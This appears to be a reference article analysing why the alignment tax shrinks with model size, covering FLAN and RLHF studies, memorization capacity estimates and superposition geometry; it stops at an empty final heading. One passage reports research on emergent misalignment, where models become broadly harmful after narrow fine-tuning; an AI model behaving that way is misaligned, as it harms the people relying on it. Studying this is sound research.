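# Spare capacity and task interference as explanations for a scale-dependent alignment tax

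## The alignment tax, its link to model size, and the capacity hypothesis

The alignment tax is the performance a language model loses on other tasks when developers train or prompt it to be helpful, harmless or safe. In 2021 and 2022, two research groups found that this loss depended on model size. Small models got worse at general tasks after such training, while the largest models got better. One explanation, the capacity hypothesis, is that a large network has room to add the new behaviour, while a small network has to lose some existing ability. "Capacity" can mean several things, and each meaning needs its own evidence.

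### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers also known as weights, come to encode grammar, facts and many skills. Post-training is all the training that follows. One form of it is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on tasks phrased as instructions, with correct answers supplied. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a second network, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

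Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much post-training changes what a model is likely to write. For a trained model $\pi$ and its starting point $\pi_0$, it is the average of $\log \pi - \log \pi_0$ over text that $\pi$ writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move further apart. Developers can also limit what they train. For example, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to selected weight matrices, where each correction is the product of two thin matrices.

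### Measuring the tax

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as the score before minus the score after, on a fixed evaluation suite:

$$\text{tax} = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

Here $S_{\text{before}}$ is the model's score on the suite before safety training, and $S_{\text{after}}$ is its score on the same suite afterwards. A model that goes from 60 points to 57 has a tax of 3 points. If the score rises, the tax is negative, which is an alignment bonus.

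The measured tax depends on which model is used as the baseline. The formula starts from a pretrained model, but the experiments by Sun and colleagues start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training. *Safety Tax* (2025) starts from models that have just had reasoning training, and finds that safety training then lowers their reasoning ability. The measured tax also depends on what the suite measures. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) defines the tax as the extra gap in uncertainty between model and human writers that appears after instruction tuning, and uses no task score. That gap shrinks with size within the OLMo and Gemma model families. The trend resembles the older findings, though it concerns a narrower range of prose rather than a lost skill.

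The term "alignment tax" once had a wider sense. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) used it for the total cost of insisting on aligned systems, and LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes developer time and extra compute as well as lost performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) already applied the term to benchmark scores, and the link with model size concerns this narrower sense.

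Some alignment training causes no measurable loss of capability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but does not support assuming an unavoidable loss. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as spread over the network, partly recoverable and sometimes negative. Partial recovery is hard to explain under the crudest version of the capacity hypothesis, since knowledge that a network has overwritten for lack of room should not be easy to recover.

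### FLAN: instruction tuning at five sizes

The earlier of the two findings came from Google, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). The team tuned a pretrained model of 137 billion (137B) parameters on 62 existing datasets that they had rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and tested each tuned model only on clusters held out of its tuning. For example, a model tested on whether one sentence follows from another had seen no dataset of that kind during tuning.

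To study the effect of model size, they tuned models of 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters on seven task clusters, about 40 tasks in all. They then tested the models on three held-out clusters: natural language inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning. Tuning substantially improved held-out scores for the 68B and 137B models but lowered them for the models of 8B and below.

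Wei and colleagues offered "one potential explanation", which is that learning the 40 or so tasks "fills the entire model capacity" in a small model, so it performs worse on new tasks. They suggested that tuning a large model uses only part of its capacity and also teaches it to follow instructions, so it can generalize with the capacity that remains. Bosma and Wei (2021) wrote in *Introducing FLAN* that small models may "not have enough parameters to perform a large number of tasks".

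The capacity hypothesis could be tested by training small models on fewer tasks. If 40 tasks use up a 2B model's capacity, ten should leave some spare, and the harm should shrink as tasks are removed from the mixture. Wei and colleagues varied the number of task clusters from one to seven and found that held-out performance rose with almost every addition and showed no sign of levelling off, but they report no such experiment for the small models.

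The small amount of training text also makes a literal reading hard to accept. The paper gives one recipe for all its models, 30,000 training steps of 8,192 tokens each. That is about 246 million tokens, fewer than the number of parameters in even the 422M model. It is hard to see how so little text could fill an 8B model's capacity unless pretraining had already used most of it.

The comparison has another weakness, unrelated to capacity. The untuned models could not handle instructions. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, the 137B model continued the English sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore tested untuned models with prompts in the style of OpenAI's GPT-3 and tuned models with instructions, so the prompts differed as well as the weights. On this test, a small model that had only failed to learn to follow instructions would look like one that had lost skills. Wei and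 colleagues also used a single split of held-out tasks, and acknowledged that several would have been better.

The harm was also not universal among small models. The same paper cites work by Mishra and colleagues in which tuning on instructions with worked examples improved a 140M model on unseen tasks. According to The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*, a later Flan study found the method compatible with a range of model sizes.

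### Bai et al.: RLHF at seven sizes

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran RLHF at Anthropic on seven models from 13M to 52B parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two answers or, when they were deliberately provoking bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The preference model learned from these choices. During the reinforcement learning stage the reward was

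$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda_{\text{KL}} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference model's score and the second term penalizes distance from the starting model. They set $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ to 0.001, so low that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

They then averaged accuracy over seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, commonsense and text completion. With zero-shot prompts, which contain only the question, RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the 13B and 52B models. With few-shot prompts, which also contain worked examples, the 13B and 52B models scored about the same as before RLHF. Bai and colleagues described the losses at small sizes as "severe" and put the boundary between small and large models at roughly 10B parameters. They also took models already trained on Python code and gave them RLHF with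 almost no code in it. Scores on a programming benchmark fell for the smaller models and rose modestly for the larger ones.

They did not find this surprising. "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability", they wrote, and they cited earlier work in which larger models are more capable, learn more from each finetuning example and forget less. The study did not itself measure forgetting or sample efficiency and relate either one to the tax.

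FLAN's explanation and Bai and colleagues' both involve model size, but they make different claims. In FLAN's explanation, the tasks fill a small model's capacity. If so, removing tasks should fix the problem in a small model, and adding enough of them should harm a large one. Bai and colleagues never mention a full network. A large model might forget less because it has spare capacity or because it needs a smaller change to learn the new behaviour. Greater sample efficiency, if anything, suggests the smaller change.

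Size was also not the only thing that varied across the seven models:

- Almost all the human feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so it suited the largest model best. Bai and colleagues raise this caveat themselves.
- Before RLHF, every model went through a stage of imitating a 52B model that had a long prompt describing good behaviour. The 52B model was imitating itself. The 13M model was imitating a network 4,000 times its size.
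- The multiple-choice format tended to help large models and hurt small ones.
- Small models were harder to train stably, and the larger ones received more RLHF. Longer training would ordinarily be expected to raise the tax on the large models, so this difference makes their bonus more striking.
- The models had the same specifications as those of Askell and colleagues, who pretrained every size on 400 billion tokens. That is about 31,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 8 for the largest.

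Developers have changed their models and training methods since both studies, so the results are better read as showing how the question arose than as measurements of anything in use today.

### What "capacity" could mean

The capacity hypothesis is that the alignment tax falls as a model grows because a larger network has more spare capacity, meaning capacity that pretraining has left unused, and so new learning overwrites less of the old. The hypothesis assumes that only the number of parameters varies, while the pretraining recipe, post-training data and evaluation suite stay fixed. If this causal claim is right, two models of different sizes with equal spare capacity should have the same tax, and a large model that has lost its spare capacity should have a tax like a small model's.

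Capacity may mean the number of bits a network's parameters can store. A network at that limit has to discard some facts or skills to take in others. In this sense of capacity, the amount of new material matters a lot, and a short list of rules about refusing harmful requests should displace very little.

Capacity may instead mean width, the number of dimensions in the network's internal representations. A network can have room to store more information and still lack enough separate directions to keep its concepts apart. If the direction that represents "this request is dangerous" overlaps with one that another skill uses, strengthening one will disturb the other.

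Conflicting updates need no shortage of either kind. Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the gradient of the loss on some general skill and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient of the safety objective. In a model with parameters $\theta$, a training step of size $\eta$ on the safety objective changes the loss on the skill, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$, to approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{safe}}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta\, \langle g_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

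When the two gradients point in opposing directions, their inner product is negative, the loss goes up, and the skill gets worse. Model size could matter because random directions are closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions, but gradients are not random, so whether larger models have fewer conflicts has to be measured. Sun and colleagues removed the part of each safety update that lay along the gradients of general skills. In a two-step safety training pipeline, this raised the average gain across their safety and general benchmarks from 33.98% to 42.74% on the Qwen model and from 19.74% to 32.98% on the Llama model. So conflict probably accounts for part of the tax at 7B and 8B. They did not test a range of sizes, and they list other possible causes, including poor data, badly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and sensitive benchmarks.

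On the saturation explanation, a model's spare capacity depends on how much it has been trained as well as on its size. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text may have little capacity left, while a model of the same size with a shorter pretraining run still has plenty. Bai and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the smallest was by far the most heavily trained for its size, and their results cannot separate the effect of size from that of saturation. Long pretraining may also make weights fragile, so that a change of fixed size does more damage even if the model has spare capacity.

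LoRA sharply cuts the number of trainable parameters but leaves the network's width and frozen weights unchanged. A claim about "capacity" therefore makes no clear prediction about LoRA unless it specifies which of these meanings it uses.

### Drift and elicitation

Two rival accounts do not rely on spare capacity. According to the drift account, small models lose more because post-training changes them more. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew as the reward rose during training, and Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of drift. More drift therefore goes with a higher tax. But when Bai and colleagues used the same preference models for every size, the curves relating reward to drift were roughly parallel, so a given gain in reward took about the same drift in a small model as in a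 large one. Drift can therefore explain the size effect only if the small models needed a larger gain in reward, drifted in some way that KL divergence misses, or moved further in the imitation stage before RLHF began.

The elicitation account holds that a large model already has the wanted behaviour from pretraining and post-training only brings it out, so there is little to store or overwrite. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses a related idea, the shallow alignment hypothesis, on which some post-training alters refusals and other visible behaviour more readily than knowledge or reasoning. The survey finds support for it in selected models but cautions that this does not show post-training affects only style. Two details in Bai and colleagues' results fit elicitation well. First, the bonus at 13B and 52B appeared in zero-shot tests and vanished once the prompt contained examples, as one would expect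 if RLHF had mostly taught the models what the questions asked for. Second, on the programming benchmark, prompting the 52B code model with a couple of coding examples, without RLHF, helped it slightly more than RLHF did. Askell and colleagues had earlier found that a long prompt alone, which changes no weights and so overwrites nothing, typically lowered small models' scores and left large models' scores about the same.

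## Whether a small model runs out of storage

The most literal version of the capacity hypothesis treats a network as a container for bits. This version is useful because the network's capacity and the demands of post-training can both be measured in bits. Researchers have measured how many bits a network can hold, and simple arithmetic gives an upper bound on how many post-training could add.

### Bits per parameter

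A network with $W$ parameters, each stored in $b$ bits, has at most $2^{bW}$ different settings. Suppose it must be able to learn any table that gives each of $K$ keys one of $V$ values. There are $V^K$ such tables and each needs its own setting, so

$$2^{bW} \geq V^K, \quad\text{or}\quad bW \geq K \log_2 V$$

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses this argument to prove how many parameters a network needs to store a given number of facts. A network with 16-bit parameters can store at most 16 bits per parameter. Trained networks store far less than that, so finding the practical limit requires experiments.

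Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 10 million imaginary people. Each person had a name and six random attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The attributes contained about 47.6 bits of information per person. They trained models of 1M to 0.5B parameters on the biographies from scratch and calculated from the models' errors how many bits they must have stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The result barely depended on the network's depth, width or architecture. At 100 exposures, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were useless text, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as they did without it.

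Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random tokens instead of facts. A model that gives a sequence $x$ the probability $p(x)$ can compress it to $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. If $x$ came from a known random source $Q$, the number of bits the model has memorized is the saving:

$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; -\log_2 Q(x) + \log_2 p(x)\big)$$

Writing down 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048 takes 704 bits. If a trained model needs only 100 bits for them, it has memorized the other 604. The saving must come from memorization because random tokens have no patterns to learn, whereas on ordinary text a model could also save bits by learning English. Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on more and more sequences until the total memorized stopped growing. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling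 the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83. The version for a 2026 conference, retitled *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same figure of 3.6.

Other estimates from 2026 are mostly lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter on random binary sequences, and storage still grew in proportion to model size.

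Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, attribute the linear growth of storage with parameter count in earlier studies to short training and limited tuning. They looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, allowing up to 40,000 exposures per fact. Counting every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. But when they left out the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token, storage grew faster than the number of parameters. If that holds for full-sized models, large ones have even more room than a fixed number of bits per parameter implies. That is far from certain, since their vocabulary grew along with the number of facts, and at the largest size the table made up 99% of the network.

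The estimates range from about 0.5 to 4 bits, depending on the data, the length of training and what counts as stored. This eightfold uncertainty matters less here than it would in many calculations, because some of the gaps below are much wider.

### How much post-training could add

The estimates in the rest of this section are this reference's own unless a source is named, and they assume 2 bits per parameter unless stated otherwise.

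A preference comparison has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most 1 bit, and less if the outcome is predictable. The labels for 200,000 comparisons therefore carry at most 200,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1B parameters can hold 2 billion bits, and the labels would take up at most one ten-thousandth of that. Even the smallest model that Bai and colleagues trained, with 13M parameters, can hold 26 million bits, and the labels would take up less than 1% of them. At the lowest measured capacity, half a bit per parameter, they would take up about 3% of that model's capacity.

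Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers gives similar numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* assumes about 1 bit of information per sampled answer, which gives 320,000 bits for a training run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. The same assumption gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning on a far larger scale. An 8B model could hold 3,000 times that amount.

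Instruction tuning is different, because the model trains on every token of an answer. FLAN's run of about 246 million tokens could supply at most about 0.5 billion bits if each token carries 2 bits. That assumption may be low. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the training signal at about 3 bits per token, and the 6M-parameter models that Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained for *Forgetting in Language Models* had a loss of 3.2 nats, or about 4.6 bits, per token on English text. The table gives the largest share of each FLAN model's total storage that the tuning data could fill.

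| Model size | 2 bits per token, 2 bits per parameter | 4.6 bits per token, 2 bits per parameter | 4.6 bits per token, 0.5 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 422M | 58% | 134% | over 500% |
| 2B | 12% | 28% | 113% |
| 8B | 3% | 7% | 28% |
| 68B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3% |

The 422M model may therefore have run out of storage. That explanation is hard to defend for the 8B model, which tuning also hurt, because even with the least favourable numbers, the data could fill little more than a quarter of the network.

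These percentages are also far too high as estimates of what the models stored. Applying the same counting method to pretraining shows how large the overestimate is. The 137B model that Wei and colleagues tuned had trained on 2.49 trillion tokens, or about 18 per parameter. At 2 bits per token, that comes to 36 bits per parameter, which is 18 times what the parameters can hold. Most of the information in a token is detail that the model never learns, such as which of several reasonable words the writer chose. The same is true of the tuning data. Some of FLAN's datasets are also so small that the model probably saw examples more than once, and repeated examples add no new information.

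So storage might matter when a very small model trains on a large set of written answers. For preference labels alone it hardly can.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Before training on preference labels, developers usually have the model imitate written answers, which contain much more information than the labels. At 2 bits per token, a 200-token answer contains up to 400 bits, so 200,000 answers contain up to 80 million bits. That is 4% of what a 1B model can hold, but three times the capacity of a 13M model. If limited storage contributed to the losses of Bai and colleagues' smallest models, the imitation stage before RLHF is a more likely cause than the preference labels.

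Thinking Machines Lab trained LoRA adapters of many sizes on two supervised datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, and the small adapters appeared to run out of capacity. Large adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Small ones kept up at first and then fell behind, and the smaller the adapter, the sooner this happened. But this shows a limit on learning new data, and the capacity hypothesis also requires the new data to push out old skills. An adapter attached to a frozen network is poorly suited to testing that.

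Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much of an adapter's capacity ordinary fine-tuning uses. They first trained adapters on random tokens and found that, on a small model, the adapters could store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. They then taught three-digit addition to a 0.5B model through an adapter with 2.2 million parameters, which at that rate could hold millions of bits. Supervised training on 2,000 examples stored about 193 bits specific to those examples. That is about a tenth of a bit per example, far below any limit based on counting tokens. The figure excludes whatever the adapter learned about addition in general, because that helps equally on examples outside the training set.

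In reinforcement learning, the model trains on long answers that it has sampled itself, so it could store more information than the labels contain. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that nearly all the information in those answers is noise. If the model samples $k$ answers to a prompt and each earns a reward of 0 or 1, the useful information is at most $k$ bits, and anything unrelated to the reward tends to cancel out over many samples.

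Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is mostly right. They repeated the addition task with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. At the same accuracy as supervised training, GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples, because the model already got most of the sums right and so correct answers were often sampled and rewarded. In another task, the researchers planted secret codes that appeared only as training targets. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none because the model almost never guessed them. Sampling therefore adds information, but mostly about answers the model was already likely to give, which take few extra bits to store.

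RLHF can supply more information, because a preference model gives a graded score that also reflects what it learned in its own pretraining. This raises the limit, but the amount is still small compared with what larger models can store. If the score for each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers had conveyed a full 16 bits, the total would be 85 million bits, about half a percent of what an 8B model can hold.

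A more basic problem is that all the capacity measurements concern facts or random strings, not skills. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to store the habit of refusing dangerous requests. The little evidence available suggests that it takes few bits, at least to bring out a skill in a capable model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, that adjust the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The 26 bytes alter a network that had already learned most of school mathematics, and they may work so well partly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

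In the same experiments, larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95% of their best performance. Large models may therefore change less when they learn something new, but the updates are so small that a lack of room in the small models cannot be the reason.

The 13 numbers also show a weakness in the arithmetic. Each one shifts several weight matrices at once, so an update that takes almost no space to store can alter behaviour across the whole network. The number of bits in an update limits how much new information it can hold, but not how much damage it does.

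The remaining objection is that the percentages above are shares of a model's total storage, when they should be shares of the storage that pretraining left unused. Marek and colleagues note that some small models train on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, and argue that such a model has no free bits and can learn only by overwriting what it already stores. The standard measurements cannot show how much storage is free. When Tan and colleagues fully fine-tuned a small pretrained model on random tokens, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, about as much as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found in models trained from scratch. That figure counts only the new sequences, so it doesn't show whether they went into empty space or replaced what the model had learned from Wikipedia.

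Yet even a full model should lose very little to preference labels if storage is the only constraint, because it has to give up only 200,000 bits to make room for 200,000 new ones. In Allen-Zhu and Li's terms, a full 1B model stores the attributes of about 42 million people and would lose those of about 4,200, far too few to show up on a benchmark. Instruction tuning on FLAN's scale could erase up to 3% of what a full 8B model stores, which might be just visible. Preference training could do serious harm to a full model only if each new bit ruined many old ones. That can happen if skills share the same weights or internal directions, but the problem is then interference, which counting bits will not detect.

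## Crowded representations: the geometry of safety and skill directions

If safety and other skills share directions inside a network, width should matter, because a wider network can keep its directions further apart. Crowding might therefore explain why small models have a higher alignment tax. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) expresses this idea as a formula, which predicts that the tax falls as networks get wider, but only down to a minimum that depends on the tasks. Young did not test the formula on models of different widths, and it does not explain why post-training improved the largest models.

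### More features than dimensions

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of $d$ numbers, its activation vector. The number $d$ is the layer's width. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the network encodes each feature of the text, such as "this is in French", as a direction in that $d$-dimensional space. For an input $x$, the activation vector is then roughly a weighted sum:

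$$h(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present. A later layer can read the feature by taking the inner product of $h$ with $w_j$. Other features don't affect the reading if all the directions are perpendicular, but a $d$-dimensional space can have only $d$ perpendicular directions. Language models seem to need far more. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that they have to represent over 50,000 different tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions.

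*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed how a network can get past this limit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it kept all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

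Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.31, so when one feature is fully active, its neighbour reads 0.31 instead of 0. The network can remove small errors by setting weak readings to zero. Errors are also smaller on average when features are rarely active, because the worst ones need several features to be active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. If each is present with probability $p$, the network makes a mistake only when both are present, and its expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing only one of the features would give an error of $p$, which is ten times larger at $p = 0.05$.

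Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Liu and colleagues later studied four families of language models, from about 100M to 70B parameters, treating each token's vector in the output layer as a feature direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as $1/d$, as it would for random directions. Shi and colleagues note that this measurement covers only the output layer and does not show what limits the rest of the network.

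If large models do work this way, "spare capacity" is a slightly misleading name for what their width provides. A wide network in superposition is less crowded than a narrow one, so a push along one direction disturbs the others less, but it has no empty dimensions for new behaviour to occupy.

### The tax rate and the tax-free gain

Young's theory starts from two kinds of direction at a single layer. The safety direction $v$ is a unit vector, and moving the activations along it makes the model safer. Each capability $i$ also has a unit vector $c_i$, which is the direction in which performance on that task rises fastest. The capability subspace contains every combination of $c_1, \dots, c_m$. The tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto this subspace:

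$$\tau = \|P v\|^2 = \cos^2 \alpha$$

Here $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace and $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and the subspace. $\tau$ is 0 if the safety direction is perpendicular to every capability direction, and 1 if it lies entirely within the capability subspace. So $\tau$ measures how much the safety and capability directions overlap, not how many benchmark points are lost.

Suppose post-training shifts the activations by a vector $\delta$ whose length is at most $B$. This budget stands in for a KL penalty, which is approximately quadratic for small changes. The safety gain is $s = \langle v, \delta\rangle$ and the change in a single capability is $q = \langle c, \delta\rangle$. The safety direction splits into a part along $c$ and a part along a perpendicular unit vector $u$:

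$$v = \cos\alpha\; c + \sin\alpha\; u$$

Any movement outside the plane of $c$ and $u$ wastes budget, since it changes neither safety nor the capability. If the shift moves $q$ along $c$, at most $\sqrt{B^2 - q^2}$ remains for $u$. The largest safety gain for a given change in capability is therefore

$$s_{\max}(q) = q\cos\alpha + \sqrt{B^2 - q^2}\,\sin\alpha$$

This curve is part of an ellipse, and it is the frontier between safety and capability. Setting $q = 0$ gives the most safety available while the capability stays exactly where it was:

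$$s_{\max}(0) = B\sin\alpha = B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

The same expression holds for many capabilities if training has to leave all of them unchanged. Because of the square root, the trade-off is milder than one would expect from the tax rate. Even at $\tau = 0.5$, training can achieve about 71% of the maximum safety gain without changing these capabilities.

Some training methods already target this free portion. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) project safety updates geometrically to preserve the model's general abilities. Young suggests that such methods work because safety is nearly perpendicular to most capabilities in current models. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns the size of the free portion and does not show that it grows with width.

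### Which overlap shrinks with width

Young divides overlap into two kinds. Intrinsic overlap comes from the tasks themselves. For example, writing persuasively and writing manipulatively may both require a model of what the reader believes, and knowledge of advanced chemistry may include what someone would need to make a dangerous compound. A wider network cannot remove this overlap, because the skills are partly the same. Incidental overlap occurs between unrelated features that lie close together only because the network has to fit many features into few dimensions, so a wider network should have less of it.

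The scaling law adds up the two parts:

$$\tau(d) \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}, \qquad \tau_0 = \sum_i \gamma_i^2$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the intrinsic overlap between safety and capability $i$, and $m'$ is the number of capabilities whose overlap is incidental. The second term treats these $m'$ capabilities as random directions. A unit vector's squared components along $d$ perpendicular axes add to 1, so its average squared overlap with a random direction is $1/d$. With $m'$ such directions, the total is about $m'/d$.

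Suppose safety has an intrinsic overlap of 0.3 with one capability, which gives $\tau_0 = 0.09$, and incidental overlap with 50 others. The table compares the formula with an exact average for random directions. In the exact average, the intrinsic overlap accounts for 0.09 of the safety direction's squared length, and the 50 random directions account for an average of $50/(d-1)$ of the remaining 0.91.

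| Width $d$ | Packing part $m'/d$ | $\tau$ from the formula | Exact average | Tax-free gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.049 | 0.139 | 0.134 | $0.93B$ |
| 8,192 | 0.006 | 0.096 | 0.096 | $0.95B$ |
| No limit | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | $0.95B$ |

The theorem does not cover this example, which breaks one of its conditions. The capability directions must be nearly perpendicular to one another, so that summing squared overlaps does not count the same overlap twice. The theorem guarantees this by requiring $m\mu < 1$, where $m$ is the number of capabilities and $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two of them. The 51 random directions form 1,275 pairs, and the largest overlap is about $3.5/\sqrt{d}$. That makes $m\mu$ about 5.6 at a width of 1,024 and about 2 at 8,192, and it drops below 1 only at a width of roughly 32,000. The exact averages show that the formula is still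 accurate here, so the condition is stricter than random directions need.

Width has little effect in this example. Making a model eight times as wide raises the tax-free gain by only two or three percent, and it takes about 190 times as many parameters, based on Liu and colleagues' estimate that the number of parameters in DeepMind's Chinchilla models grows as about the 2.5th power of width. The result depends heavily on $m'$. With 500 incidental capabilities instead of 50, the exact average falls from 0.53 to 0.15, and the tax-free gain rises from $0.68B$ to $0.92B$. Without a way to count the capability directions of a real model, we cannot use the formula to tell whether crowding is a major or negligible cause of the tax.

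### When capabilities multiply with width

The example assumes that the number of capabilities stays fixed as the network grows. If so, the packing part falls in proportion to $1/d$. If the number of capabilities grows, but more slowly than width, the packing part still approaches zero, but more slowly. It never shrinks if capabilities grow as fast as width. In that case, a model with 50 incidental capabilities at a width of 1,024 would have 400 at 8,192, and $\tau$ would stay at 0.139.

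That last possibility is plausible because larger models do learn more. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that the number of features a toy network represents depends on its width as well as on the data. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, the number of strongly represented features grew with the width $d$ roughly as $d^2/2$ until the network had represented them all. At that rate, a network would strongly represent about half a million features at a width of 1,024 and 34 million at 8,192. Their directions would span the whole space, so the tax-free gain would be zero at any width if safety training had to leave every feature unchanged.

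A feature is usually much narrower than a capability, and no benchmark tests millions of features. The studies that found the size effect used the same tests for every model, so a fixed $m'$ is the more natural assumption for explaining their results. Even if the number of capabilities grows as fast as width, so that their total squared overlap with safety does not shrink, the squared overlap between safety and any one capability still falls as $1/d$. Safety training would then disturb each skill less in a wider model, and a fixed suite of tests could show a falling tax.

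### An overlap can be a benefit

The tax rate is the square of the overlap, so it doesn't depend on the overlap's sign. Overlaps of 0.3 and −0.3 both give $\tau = 0.09$. Suppose training moves the activations along the safety direction and uses the whole budget. At that point on the frontier, safety increases by $B$ and capability changes by $B\cos\alpha$. If the angle $\alpha$ is less than 90 degrees, capability improves, which is an alignment bonus. Training produces a tax only if the angle is greater than 90 degrees.

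This conflicts with Young's own classification, which calls alignment free when $\alpha$ is near 90 degrees, a trade-off when the angle is intermediate, and entangled when $\alpha$ is near zero. Young treats the entangled case as the hard one, where each gain in safety loses almost as much capability. But at $\alpha = 0$ the frontier reduces to $s = q$, so safety and capability rise together. Young's description fits two directions that point in opposite ways, as when making a model safe means removing a dangerous skill. The squared overlap measures the alignment tax correctly only if training must leave the capability unchanged, without even improving it.

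In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues provide evidence that overlap can strengthen a neighbouring feature. They study emergent misalignment, the tendency of some models to become harmful in general after fine-tuning on a narrow task that is not itself harmful. They derive an account in which amplifying one feature also strengthens nearby harmful features, with a larger effect on more similar ones, and test it on several language models. The same mechanism could also strengthen a useful skill.

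Incidental overlaps should be positive about as often as negative. A safety update would then help about half of the unrelated skills slightly and hurt the other half, and the changes would tend to cancel in an average over benchmarks. Bai and colleagues instead found a large average loss in small models. Random overlap can produce such a loss if pretraining has already brought each skill close to its best setting, so that a shift in either direction does harm. The damage would then grow with the square of the shift, and squared overlap would be the right thing to measure. But this is a second-order effect, and the theory is first-order. At an exact optimum, performance has no direction of fastest increase, so $c_i$ isn't defined.

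In Wei and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning lowered scores at 8B parameters and raised them at 68B. If width scaled as in the Chinchilla models, the larger model was about 2.3 times as wide, which would cut the packing part of the overlap by a little more than half. A smaller overlap can shrink a loss but not turn it into a gain, so the gain must come from something else, such as better instruction following. Crowding could at most determine how much of that gain the model keeps.

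### What one layer and one average leave out

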